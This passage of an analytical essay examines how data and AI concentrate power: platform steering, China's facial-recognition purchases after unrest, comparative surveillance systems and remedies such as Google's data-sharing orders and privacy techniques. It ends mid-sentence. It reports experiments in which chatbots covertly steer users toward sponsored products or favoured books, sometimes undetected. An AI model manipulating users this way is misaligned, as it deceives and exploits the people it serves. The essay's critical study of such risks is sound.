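Here *z*(*u*) is what user *u* does now, and *z_f*(*u*) is what the same user would do if the company took action *f*. Suppose a new ranking makes half of a site's users watch ten more minutes of news a day and the other half ten fewer. Average viewing stays the same, but the average distance between *z*(*u*) and *z_f*(*u*) is ten minutes. If no other action would have a bigger effect, the site's performative power over news viewing is ten minutes a day. Researchers don't have to test every possible action, because performative power is at least as large as the effect of any one of them.

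The definition of performative power separates two ways a company can profit from data. It can learn what people already want and predict it better, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power gains little from steering.

Personalisation increases this power in their model. Suppose three video makers would spend up to 2, 5 and 8 hours a week adapting their videos to keep a site's recommendations, and would give up if the site demanded more. If the site must set one rule for everybody, it does best by demanding 5 hours. The first video maker gives up and the other two comply, for a total of 10 hours. If the site knows each person's limit and can set separate rules, it can get 15 hours.

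Competition reduces performative power. In the model, two companies whose services are perfect substitutes may have no such power, because users would switch rather than put up with either company's demands. Real services are seldom perfect substitutes. An assistant that has learned a user's habits is harder to leave, so its developer has some room to steer that user even if a rival's assistant is just as good.

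Shopping experiments suggest that AI assistants could steer what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one product in five was sponsored, so random choice would have led about 20 percent of people to pick a sponsored one. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 55.5 percent picked one, even though the researchers had labelled the sponsored products and warned people that the chatbot would promote some of them. Simply ranking sponsored products higher also raised their share above 20 percent. In an earlier experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a chatbot that recommended books and favoured one of them changed the choice of 36 percent of participants. It still had an effect on people who correctly guessed which book it was favouring.

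Whether data makes this kind of steering harmful depends partly on how quickly buyers notice a bad product. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that repeatedly offers a user one of several products, while the user slowly learns how good each one is. Some products are "glossy", meaning they temporarily seem better than they are. With enough data on how people react to its products, the platform can tell which ones are glossy, but the user can't.

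Suppose a good app earns the platform $5 a month for two years, or $120 in total. A poor but glossy app earns $12 a month until the user realises it is no good. If that takes two months, the poor app earns only $24, so the platform makes more by recommending the good one. If it takes a year, the poor app earns $144, and the platform makes more by recommending it instead. Whether the same data helps or harms the user therefore depends on how quickly she recognises a poor app.

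Acemoglu and colleagues also find that a wider choice of products can make users worse off, because it gives the platform more glossy, low-quality ones to offer. The problem wouldn't show up in sales figures, since people would be choosing these products willingly. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, makes the related point that AI systems in general may become very good at satisfying wants they helped create.

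## Do surveillance and political power feed each other?

Surveillance may help a government stop people from acting on opinions it can't change. In the political form of the information flywheel, surveillance helps a government stay in power, and the government then buys more surveillance. Its suppliers gain money and data, which they use to build better systems. Economists have tested several of these links in China. This section begins with an older debate about whether a central authority can make good use of so much information.

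### Can a central authority know enough?

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shipper who fills half-empty cargo ships, for example, knows which ones have space this week. To turn such facts into statistics for the capital, officials lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be the ones that matter. Prices avoid this problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and factories use less of it without having to know why.

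The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) warned in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* that AI could erase many of democracy's practical advantages. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that twentieth-century technology made it inefficient to concentrate too much data in one place, but that machine learning might reverse this and turn the main handicap of authoritarian regimes into their greatest advantage.

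AI answers part of Hayek's objection. A ministry no longer has to reduce a million delivery records to one average, because a model can read them all. But the model can't read what nobody has written down, such as a shopkeeper's hunch that a regular customer is about to stop paying. Prices also give people a reason to act on what they know, which a government questionnaire does not.

But staying in power takes much less knowledge than planning an economy. Police who want to find the organisers of a strike don't need to know what tin is worth to every factory. So even if Hayek is right about planning, surveillance could still work well enough to protect a government, though the country might be poorer than it would have been otherwise.

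### When people hide what they think

The main reply to Harari is that repression distorts the data. Someone who could lose her job for criticising the governor will praise him online, and a model analysing her posts will classify her as a supporter. Suppose 40 percent of a city's residents oppose a new tax, but three quarters of them pretend to support it. Officials who count stated opinions will find 10 percent opposed. Analysing ten times as many posts won't correct the error, just as more ratings from flattered users would not have corrected ChatGPT's sycophancy.

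*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) also describes how a government that silences independent sources comes to depend for information on regional officials and the security services, who can use this dependence to pursue their own aims. For example, a provincial official whose land seizures caused a riot is unlikely to report the cause.

China's government has tried to avoid this. According to Karpa and colleagues, its censors leave a lot of criticism online and concentrate on removing posts that might lead to collective action. The central government can then read complaints about a corrupt mayor while making it hard for the people complaining to organise. Heavier censorship can backfire. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, some users turned to software to get round the block and came across other banned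 material.

This reply to Harari is stronger for opinions than for behaviour. People can praise a mayor without meaning it, but it is much harder for them to hide their faces from cameras as they cross a city every day. Facial recognition doesn't depend on people's honesty, so it is probably one of the most favourable cases for the political cycle.

### Protests and police purchases in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested the cycle with three sets of records:

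- 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, from a database that extracts events from news reports
- almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between public security agencies, such as the police, and facial recognition companies
- the software that 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies registered with the government, as the law requires

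Some of the contracts were very large. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

When unrest in a prefecture (a local government area that usually contains a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, its police bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. By the study's summary figures, roughly 18 more incidents led to 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This suggests that they were using the software rather than buying it just for show.

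But something else might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A fast-growing city, for example, might have more protests and also more money for technology. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm in a particular city can affect whether people protest there too, but it presumably doesn't affect whether the local police were already planning to buy software. The researchers had an algorithm choose the most useful predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combinations of them, and whether there was unrest elsewhere that day, then looked only at the unrest that these predictors explained.

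Purchases still rose after unrest, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. These estimates depend on how the algorithm randomly splits the data. The median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24, close to the estimate that doesn't use weather. It therefore seems fairly certain that unrest increases purchases, but the larger figures may overstate the effect.

### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Beraja and colleagues examined how strongly unrest responded to weather that favoured it. If facial recognition works, the same weather should cause less unrest in prefectures where the police have already bought more of it. Simply comparing unrest in prefectures with a lot of facial recognition and those with little would be misleading, because unrest is one reason that police buy it.

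The researchers found that the effect of the weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller with one standard deviation more AI. If good protest weather would otherwise lead to 12 extra incidents, it would lead to about nine with that much more AI. In the simplest version of the analysis, this result is significant only at the 10 percent level, which is weaker than the 5 percent level economists usually want, but it meets the 5 percent level once the researchers control for population.

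Cameras alone did not change the effect of the weather, but AI and cameras together reduced it by more than half. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and banks did not clearly reduce the effect, which counts against the idea that prefectures with modern, well-run governments simply have calmer citizens. The amount of recent unrest made no clear difference either.

These results show that where there is more surveillance, unrest increases less under conditions that favour it. But in average weather, a larger combined stock of AI and cameras was associated with more unrest, perhaps because police buy most where they expect trouble. Because police chose how much to buy, using changes in the weather only partly solves the problem of separating cause from effect.

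The data on unrest is also imperfect because it includes only events that news organisations reported. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone, and they found similar numbers in reports from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Protests may also fall because people are more afraid of the cameras, even if their grievances haven't changed.

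### What happened to the companies

Beraja and colleagues also tested whether political demand improves the technology. They studied companies that won their first public security contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, such a company produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as a system for recognising shoppers. The commercial share is less certain than the total because the language-processing program that sorted products by customer was only about 72 percent accurate.

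Winning any government contract might help a company, so the researchers also compared companies that won public security contracts with companies that won contracts from other public bodies in prefectures with similar levels of unrest. The public security contracts led to about ten more products than the other contracts. When the researchers adjusted for company size and contract value, the difference fell to about four and could have been due to chance. They argue that this adjustment removes too much, because a large budget is one of the ways political demand helps a company. That is fair, but it is still unclear how much of the gain came from data and how much from money.

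Companies with public security contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting, according to the study. But exports were rare. The data include only 176 export deals, and about 1 percent of companies with contracts from restless prefectures exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The estimated gain from a public security contract, 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points, is larger than that 1 percent. The estimates give more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, which may explain the mismatch, but a few large exporters could account for much of the result.

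Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer, and some may have benefited. The researchers could not tell whether facial recognition had drawn talent and money away from other kinds of AI.

### Separating the data from the money

Three of the four researchers, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, had already tried to isolate the value of the data in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022). They compared companies that had all won a first contract from a public security agency. Some worked for prefectures with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and the rest for prefectures with fewer. All the companies got money and an official customer, but those in the first group probably got much more video to train their software on.

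Over three years, the companies with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, a gain of 20.2 percent over their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government, so the government work did not crowd out the commercial work. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts.

The researchers then tested other explanations for the difference:

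- Data-rich contracts might have been worth more, involved different work or come from richer places. Allowing for all three barely changed the result.
- Such a contract might have improved a company's reputation. But the effect was still there for subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract.
- Political connections might have helped. The effect remained when the researchers left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out companies working in their home province.

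Companies also submitted lower bids for data-rich contracts, which suggests that they were willing to give up some money for the data.

This is good evidence that government data can improve commercial AI, but the extra cameras account for only about a quarter of the gain among companies with data-rich contracts, because companies with data-poor contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the same three years. Data may account for more of the gain than that, since even a data-poor contract comes with some video. The researchers could not see what data any company received, so they used the number of cameras as a stand-in.

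### Is it a flywheel or a thermostat?

The two studies support each link in the political cycle, but they don't show that the cycle accelerates. One link could even slow it down. If police buy facial recognition because of unrest, and facial recognition reduces unrest, they will have less reason to buy more.

Purchases can keep growing only if something other than unrest drives them. Officials might buy in advance because they fear protests, but Beraja and colleagues found only slightly higher purchases in the quarters just before unrest. Police in quiet places might also buy because the products get better and cheaper. Public security contracts rose steadily after 2013, so unrest was probably not the only cause, and national surveillance programmes may have been another. Neither study measures how much improving the software increases later purchases, which is needed to calculate a loop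 gain.

Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for its progress in AI. They describe most of the new software as small improvements rather than major inventions, and accept that an autocracy could still damage its technology industry by seizing companies or intimidating their owners.

### From facial recognition to language models

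Both studies cover facial recognition before ChatGPT, and their findings apply only partly to language models. Police video is close to ideal training data for a system that matches faces, but personal records do little to improve a language model, so the link between government data and better commercial products is probably weaker for language models.

Better language models could strengthen political control more than better facial recognition does. A government can use facial recognition to find someone who attended a protest, but it can use a language model to read the messages of people who are only discussing one. Those people can hide their thoughts more easily than their faces, though, and they may switch to coded language or meet in person.

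In 2021 Karpa and colleagues predicted that China might overtake the United States in AI if large datasets mattered most over the next decade, and that the United States might stay ahead if new ideas mattered more. Chinese models were still a few months behind in December 2026, so surveillance data has evidently not given China an overall lead. But Chinese developers had far less computing power, so this is a poor test of how much the data helped.

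### Could a regime become impossible to remove?

Some writers on catastrophic risk think AI could help governments prevent social progress as well as deal with protests. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, point out that the abolition of slavery and votes for women required people to challenge those in power through social movements, elections and occasionally revolution. They suggest that many of these advances might never have come if those in power had possessed perfect surveillance, influence operations and automated enforcement.

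Each tool would block a different stage of resistance. Surveillance would find the organisers early, influence would leave them with fewer followers, and automated enforcement would make the government less dependent on police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A regime or small group with all three might survive even if most people wanted it gone.

Grey and Segerie cite the 48.6 percent increase in software as evidence of a self-reinforcing cycle. It does suggest that repression can pay for better technology. To get from there to a regime that nobody can remove, the argument needs several further assumptions:

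- Surveillance has to work against mass movements. The Chinese study measured local incidents, and a camera system that helps police find 50 protesters may not help much when 500,000 people are in the streets.
- It has to work against insiders too. Karpa and colleagues distinguish revolts from below from palace coups, and the evidence on facial recognition concerns only revolts. The generals and officials who run a surveillance system are also well placed to switch it off.
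- AI has to change minds in the government's favour, and the change has to last. In experiments most of the effect faded within months, though a regime could also block its rivals' messages.
- Enforcement has to need very few people. Chinese police hired fewer officers after buying AI, but they still needed officers to make arrests.
- Opponents must not gain as much from AI as the government does. They could use it to protect their communications or find weaknesses in the surveillance system.
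- The regime has to survive wars, economic crises and the deaths of its leaders.

A small group trying to take over a democracy would also have to get control of systems that many different agencies and companies run.

The claim that surveillance can make a regime permanent is much stronger than the claim that it improves control. Suppose a regime has a 4 percent chance of falling each year. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.96 to the power of 100, or about 2 percent. If surveillance cut the yearly risk by a quarter, as it cut the effect of the weather on Chinese protests, that chance would rise to about 5 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, the regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.1 percent, one fortieth of the original 4 percent.

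Much more capable AI might make a government permanent, and waiting for proof would be a mistake if the result were irreversible. But the Chinese evidence supports only a cycle that makes protest harder, which is a much weaker effect.

### Does the cycle need an autocracy?

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems under different kinds of government. They used audits, procurement notices, leaked documents and investigative reporting to trace how each developed, and looked for features that help officials coerce people or avoid oversight.

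| System and place | Purpose | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, United States | Reads car number plates | Informal data sharing helps federal agencies get round state laws |
| Facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public places | Police have wide discretion, and procedures vary |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Looked for welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
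| Lavender, Gaza | Picks out suspected militants for Israel's military | Analysts spent about 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | Combines medical, location, phone and other records | Simple rules determined whom officials detained |
| Sfera, Moscow | Lets metro passengers pay with their faces | Police used it to find people who had protested |

Moscow's Sfera system shows how easily a government can turn a convenience into a means of control. Officials introduced it to speed up payments, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Police also arrested past protesters just before public holidays, before any new protest had begun. Russia's law on biometric data exempts law enforcement from its restrictions.

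In both democracies and autocracies, Sania and colleagues found weak rules against misuse, human checks that existed mostly on paper and agencies that combined databases. They conclude that the type of government doesn't fully explain where these features appear. American police who search Flock's records must give a reason, for example, but some enter reasons too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper. Sania and colleagues also stress that harm doesn't require advanced AI. The Xinjiang system collects data with sophisticated computer vision, then applies crude rules to it.

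However, the study can't show that the type of government makes little difference. The researchers chose only six systems, partly because public information about them was available. They looked for features that enable repression and left those that might prevent it for later work. A vague search log in an American police department and mass detention in Xinjiang can both count as weak oversight, but their consequences are very different. Of the six systems, only SlimmeCheck is known to have ended through a formal decision, which Amsterdam officials made after audits found bias.

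The commercial half of the cycle probably doesn't depend on autocracy. Any government can pay a company to analyse its records, and the company can use what it learns in other products. Beraja and colleagues compare China's facial recognition industry with military research in the United States and Israel. Flock's camera network, which covers more than 6,000 American cities, can also grow without a central plan. Each new camera makes the records more useful to everyone with access. Because police, businesses and residents' associations all take part, none of them can shut the network down alone.

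The political half of the cycle is different in a democracy, because voters can remove a government even if it has many cameras. The police and their suppliers may gain more from the cycle than politicians do, since a new mayor inherits the old one's cameras and contracts. Surveillance would keep a mayor in office only if officials used it against the opposition and the courts, press and voters didn't stop them. The Chinese evidence becomes more relevant as those checks weaken.

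Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney think surveillance could protect the existing order even without such abuse. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), they argue that people who expect AI to notice every broken rule will censor themselves and conform. Same-sex relationships and cannabis use became widely accepted before they became legal. This was possible only because some people broke the law and mostly got away with it. If AI had caught all of them, others might never have changed their minds. Schneier and Penney do not measure how many people would change their behaviour, and some of those early lawbreakers were willing to be arrested. But such surveillance could preserve old laws even with free elections, because voters would seldom see anyone living differently.

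## Which rules and techniques weaken the cycle?

Laws and engineering choices affect how strong each link in the cycle is. They determine whether Google has to share its search records, how long a city may keep camera footage, and whether police need a warrant to get a phone's location history. Most remedies weaken one link and don't affect the others, but a few strengthen one link while weakening another.

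### Making the leader share its data

Prüfer and Schottmüller's model predicts that data-driven markets tip towards monopoly, but they also find that companies can prevent this by sharing their user data. In their cost formula, an improvement that costs a company with 80 percent of the market 0.04 costs its smaller rival 0.10. If both could use all the data, each would pay 0.02. If privacy filters made the leader's data half as useful, the rival would pay 0.06. Sharing therefore helps even when the data is imperfect, but it helps less as the filters remove more of the data's usefulness.

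The United States and the European Union have both ordered Google to share search data. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal trial judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini assistant, but didn't make Google sell Chrome. He also ordered the company to give qualified competitors some data from its search index and some records of how users respond to results.

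*Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) repeats some of the court's evidence on scale. Google collects as much data in 13 months as Bing does in 17.5 years. Of the 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into either search engine in one week, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4 percent only on Bing. The second comparison makes Bing's position look worse than it is, because it counts each phrase once, however many people typed it.

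Both sides have appealed. Google wants the monopoly ruling overturned (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026), while the government thinks the remedies are too weak. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google has also told Mehta's court that the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond his decision (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

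The government's main complaint is about money rather than data. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, a practice Mehta allowed. The experiment in which Google users were paid to try Bing supports that priority, because changing the default won Bing far more users than sharing Google's click data did in the simulation.

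Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now ruled that Google broke the law but let it keep its competitive weapons. The second case concerned advertising technology. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

### Europe's search-data duty

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes special duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after anonymising any personal data.

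Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, but there was little demand. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* puts this down partly to Google's privacy filters, which removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries. On 16 July 2026 the Commission, which enforces the DMA, told Google in detail what to share instead. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, describes the earlier dataset, which differed from the new one in several ways:

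| | Google's offer from 2024 | The Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Which queries pass | At least 30 signed-in users typed the identical text in 13 months | At least 50 signed-in users typed each word or name in 13 months, and the query isn't unusually long |
| Location | Country | Small region, such as a Spanish province |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As little as seven days |
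| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Included if they offer search |

The first row matters most because it affects rare queries, where the small search engine Cliqz was still improving when it ran out of data. Suppose only one person searches for "ferry with wheelchair access that takes large dogs". Google's old filter would delete that query because nobody else typed it, but the new filter would keep it because every word in it is common.

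Chatbots may use the data to find and rank web pages for their answers, but not to train general-purpose models, profile consumers or systematically copy Google's results. The Commission included chatbots to keep Google's advantage in search from extending to its own chatbots. The duty covers records of searches, though, so it does little about what a developer learns from its users' conversations.

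Google will charge only what sharing costs it, plus a limited return on capital. This keeps the price down, but Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* points out that it also leaves Google with almost nothing to gain from selling the data and a strong incentive to delay or degrade it. The same analysis criticises the entry conditions, which require a search engine to have 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of operation there or, if it is younger, more than €50 million in investment. These conditions keep out shell companies, but also skilled newcomers with little money, who might gain the most from the data.

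Aurélien Mähl of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that wants the data, told a podcast that recipients face strict audits while nobody outside Google audits the filters and costs it reports. He said the duty "lives and dies on enforcement". The Commission does review Google's cost estimates and Google's software for detecting personal data, but this is not an independent audit.

Google must start sharing search data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google appealed to the EU's court in Luxembourg in September, and The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that it also asked the court to suspend the order during the appeal. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing*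 (2026) recommends the approach as a model for other countries, but nobody has yet seen whether it works.

### Limits on keeping and reusing data

Data is worth less to its holder if the law restricts what the holder can do with it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, has two rules of this kind. Purpose limitation means a company that collects personal data for one purpose generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one. Storage limitation means the company can't keep the data longer than that purpose requires.

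If the city with 2,000 cameras had to overwrite footage after thirty days, a search could cover at most 1.44 million hours, compared with 17.5 million if the city kept footage for a year. The software would be just as good in both cases, but the thirty-day rule would leave much less of each resident's past to search.

There is some evidence that such rules reduce data collection. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared companies' use of cloud computing in the EU and the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European companies stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than comparable American ones. But stored data is a crude measure of privacy, since a company may delete old machine logs and keep its customers' addresses.

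Deleting raw data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) therefore made Everalbum, a photo app, delete both users' pictures and the facial recognition models it had developed with them. This kind of order weakens the cycle directly, because the company also loses the improvements it gained from the data. It would be much harder to apply the same remedy to a general language model, where one person's data is a tiny part of the training text and retraining might cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

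A deletion promise can also fail for reasons outside the company's control. From May to September 2025, a US court order required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. Collecting less data is safer than promising to delete it, because a company can't hand over conversations it never stored.

Police and intelligence agencies are the biggest gap. The GDPR doesn't cover criminal investigations, which have their own EU rules, or national security.

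### Warrants for bought data

US agencies can buy some records that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would ban them from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House of Representatives passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate didn't vote on it.

The same month, the House considered requiring a warrant before officials search for Americans in messages collected under Section 702, the foreign surveillance provision. The proposal failed on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years, so it faced the question again in April 2026. In March 2026, the ACLU and CDT brief in the Anthropic case still described warrantless searches and purchases as current practice.

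Opponents say warrants are too slow in an emergency, and that analysts often need to search before they have enough evidence to get one, for instance to find out which Americans a foreign hacker is targeting. They also argue that the FBI shouldn't need a judge's permission to see data an advertiser can buy, to which the usual reply is that the FBI, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people.

The number of searches is a weaker objection to requiring warrants than it used to be. The government counted about 57,000 FBI searches for Americans under Section 702 in 2023 and about 5,500 in 2024. If a warrant application took ten hours, 5,500 of them would require about 30 full-time lawyers, a real burden but not a prohibitive one for an agency the size of the FBI.

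The case for warrants gets stronger as analysis takes less labour. A judge has to consider each application separately, so requiring warrants would restore part of the limit that labour once placed on surveillance. The requirement wouldn't affect records that agencies already hold, such as tax files or footage from their own cameras.

Some rules restrict the trade in personal data. In 2024 the FTC banned X-Mode, which had sold location data from prayer and dating apps, from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches. California lets residents ask every registered data broker to delete their data with a single request, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. In 2025 Montana restricted its own police from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, though a state law like this doesn't bind the FBI.

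### Training where the data sits

Some techniques let a developer learn from data without collecting it in one place. In federated learning, which Google has used to improve the word suggestions on its Gboard phone keyboard, the data stays on people's devices:

1. A server sends the current model to many phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy on what its owner has typed.
3. The phones send back the changes to the model's parameters, but not the text.
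4. The server averages the changes, updates the model and starts again.

If three phones would raise a parameter from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6, the new value is their average, 1.3. These updates can still reveal the text used to compute them. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) reconstructed images and sentences from the updates a device would send. Developers can reduce this risk by encrypting the updates so that only their sum is visible to the server.

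Federated learning protects privacy much more than it protects competition. The company that runs the server still gets the improved model, and a company with a billion phones still learns more than one with a million. Federated learning may even let a company learn from data that users would never have agreed to upload.

Federated learning helps competition more when several small data holders run it together. In *Federated Learning Enables Big Data for Rare Cancer Boundary Detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model at 71 sites on brain scans from 6,314 patients, without any hospital having to send its scans to another. The model was 33 percent better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons would target. Hospitals have a common interest in better diagnosis, but rival search engines may not trust each other enough to try this.

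### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Suppose a health service wants to publish how many of its 10,000 patients have a certain illness. The answer is 312, including Anna. Someone who knew the health of the other 9,999 patients could subtract them and find out about her, so the service adds a random number and publishes, say, 310 or 315. For every result it might publish, the method must ensure that

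probability with Anna's record ≤ *e*^ε × probability without it

and also that this holds with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. For a simple count, the service can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, in which numbers near zero are the most likely, with an average size of 1/ε.

With ε = 0.5, the published number is wrong by two patients on average, less than 1 percent of the total. Since *e*^0.5 is about 1.65, someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that Anna was ill could become at most 62 percent sure. But the protection weakens with each additional count that includes her. If the service published ten separate counts, each with ε = 0.5, the ε values would add up to 5, and that person could become up to 99 percent sure.

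Noise also hides rare cases by design. An error of two patients hardly matters in a count of 312, but it makes the count useless for a village with one case. Similarly, a search log published using a method that hides whether any one person's record is present can't include a query that only one person typed.

Differential privacy has made language models less capable. VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with the technique in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee also covers only what Anna's own record adds. If the health data shows that night-shift nurses often get the illness, an insurer can charge Anna more for being a night-shift nurse, even if her record was never in the dataset.

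### Can privacy techniques justify more surveillance?

Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) argue in *You Still See Me* that privacy techniques can widen surveillance, because companies use them to show compliance with data protection law and can then extract data that would otherwise have been off limits. The techniques they discuss include federated learning, homomorphic encryption (computing on data while it stays encrypted) and private set intersection, which lets two organisations find the records they have in common without showing each other the rest.

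Suppose a police force wants to know which people on its watchlist use a certain clinic, but the clinic refuses to hand over its patient list. Private set intersection could let the police learn only the names that appear on both lists, and both sides could truthfully say they had kept everyone else's records confidential. But the patients on the watchlist would be no better off than if the clinic had handed over the whole list.

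Privacy techniques lower the legal and public-relations risks of using data, which can strengthen the incentive to collect it. How often this happens is unclear, because *You Still See Me* works from illustrations and doesn't estimate how much surveillance would have gone ahead without these techniques. Some of them also make beneficial research possible, such as the brain tumour study. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian want to keep the techniques but judge them by how well they protect people. A regulator who followed this advice would ask what the clinic's data was for before asking how well it was encrypted.

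### Bargaining as a group

One person who threatens to stop giving data to a chatbot has no bargaining power, because the developer wouldn't notice. Supporters of collective bargaining hope a large group would have some. Members could authorise a union or cooperative to negotiate over payment, permitted uses or deletion, and to withhold their data if talks failed.

Diminishing returns help a developer withstand a data strike, just as they help a smaller rival catch up. In the earlier scaling-law example, with a floor of 5 percent and a data term of 10 points, losing a tenth of the data would raise the error rate from 15 to about 15.3 percent, and losing half would raise it to about 17.3 percent. A group has more power if its data is hard to replace, as it might be for most of a country's radiologists or the speakers of a small language.

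When people sell data that reveals something about others, they also unintentionally lower the price of everyone's data, as *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows. If a thousand of a woman's neighbours have sold their shopping records, a company can already guess a lot about hers, so it will pay her little and she loses little more privacy by selling.

A company required to pay for content can also stop carrying it. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay news publishers, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there, and publishers lost readers who had come from those sites. Google kept carrying news and agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year.

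Authors did better in 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a class action. But the judge had already ruled that training on the books was lawful. The authors had bargaining power because Anthropic had downloaded and kept pirated copies, so a developer that buys its books faces less legal risk. Independent producers who negotiate prices together may also break competition law unless a government exempts them.

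### Public data pools

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes a public trust that would gather text from the web and, on the public's behalf, license it to AI developers for a share of their revenue. The trust could spread the benefits of training data and refuse to license it to developers that misuse it. But it would have power only if it could stop developers from scraping the same pages for free, which would require new laws and a way to check what a model was trained on.

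Simpler pools already exist, such as Mozilla's Common Voice, which collects recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. Anyone can use them to train speech recognition, including in languages that companies neglect. An open pool makes it easier for newcomers to compete, but it also helps Google. If computing power limits the newcomers, the company with the most computers may benefit most from the pool.

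Governments need public trust to pool personal records, and they have lost it quickly. England's health service planned to combine family doctors' records in a programme called care.data, but it explained poorly who would get them. More than a million people opted out, and the government closed the programme in 2016. Opt-outs also damage the data, because people who leave may differ from those who stay.

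A public pool also gives a state control of the data. The officials who set it up may have good intentions, but a later government will inherit it and can use whatever powers it has to change the rules. The risk is small for old newspapers and much larger for medical or location records, which is a good reason to keep training pools separate from records about identifiable people.

### When competition and privacy conflict

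Search records that help a rival also reveal what people wanted to know, and Google's appeal relies on this. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, as warning of "irreversible harm to user privacy". Google has a commercial interest in that argument, but two teams of researchers have tested the Commission's filters on data that Google supplied, and both were able to identify people.

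d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, played the part of an attacker. They picked 98,501 people who had, for example, attended conferences or sports events, built profiles of them from public sources and looked for their searches. Google's staff checked the suspected matches and confirmed 0.094 percent, or about 93 people. Each took about three hours and cost €105, which the researchers say wouldn't deter an attacker.

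They still judged the risk insignificant, because they had set the threshold at 0.47 percent. They treat risk as a product:

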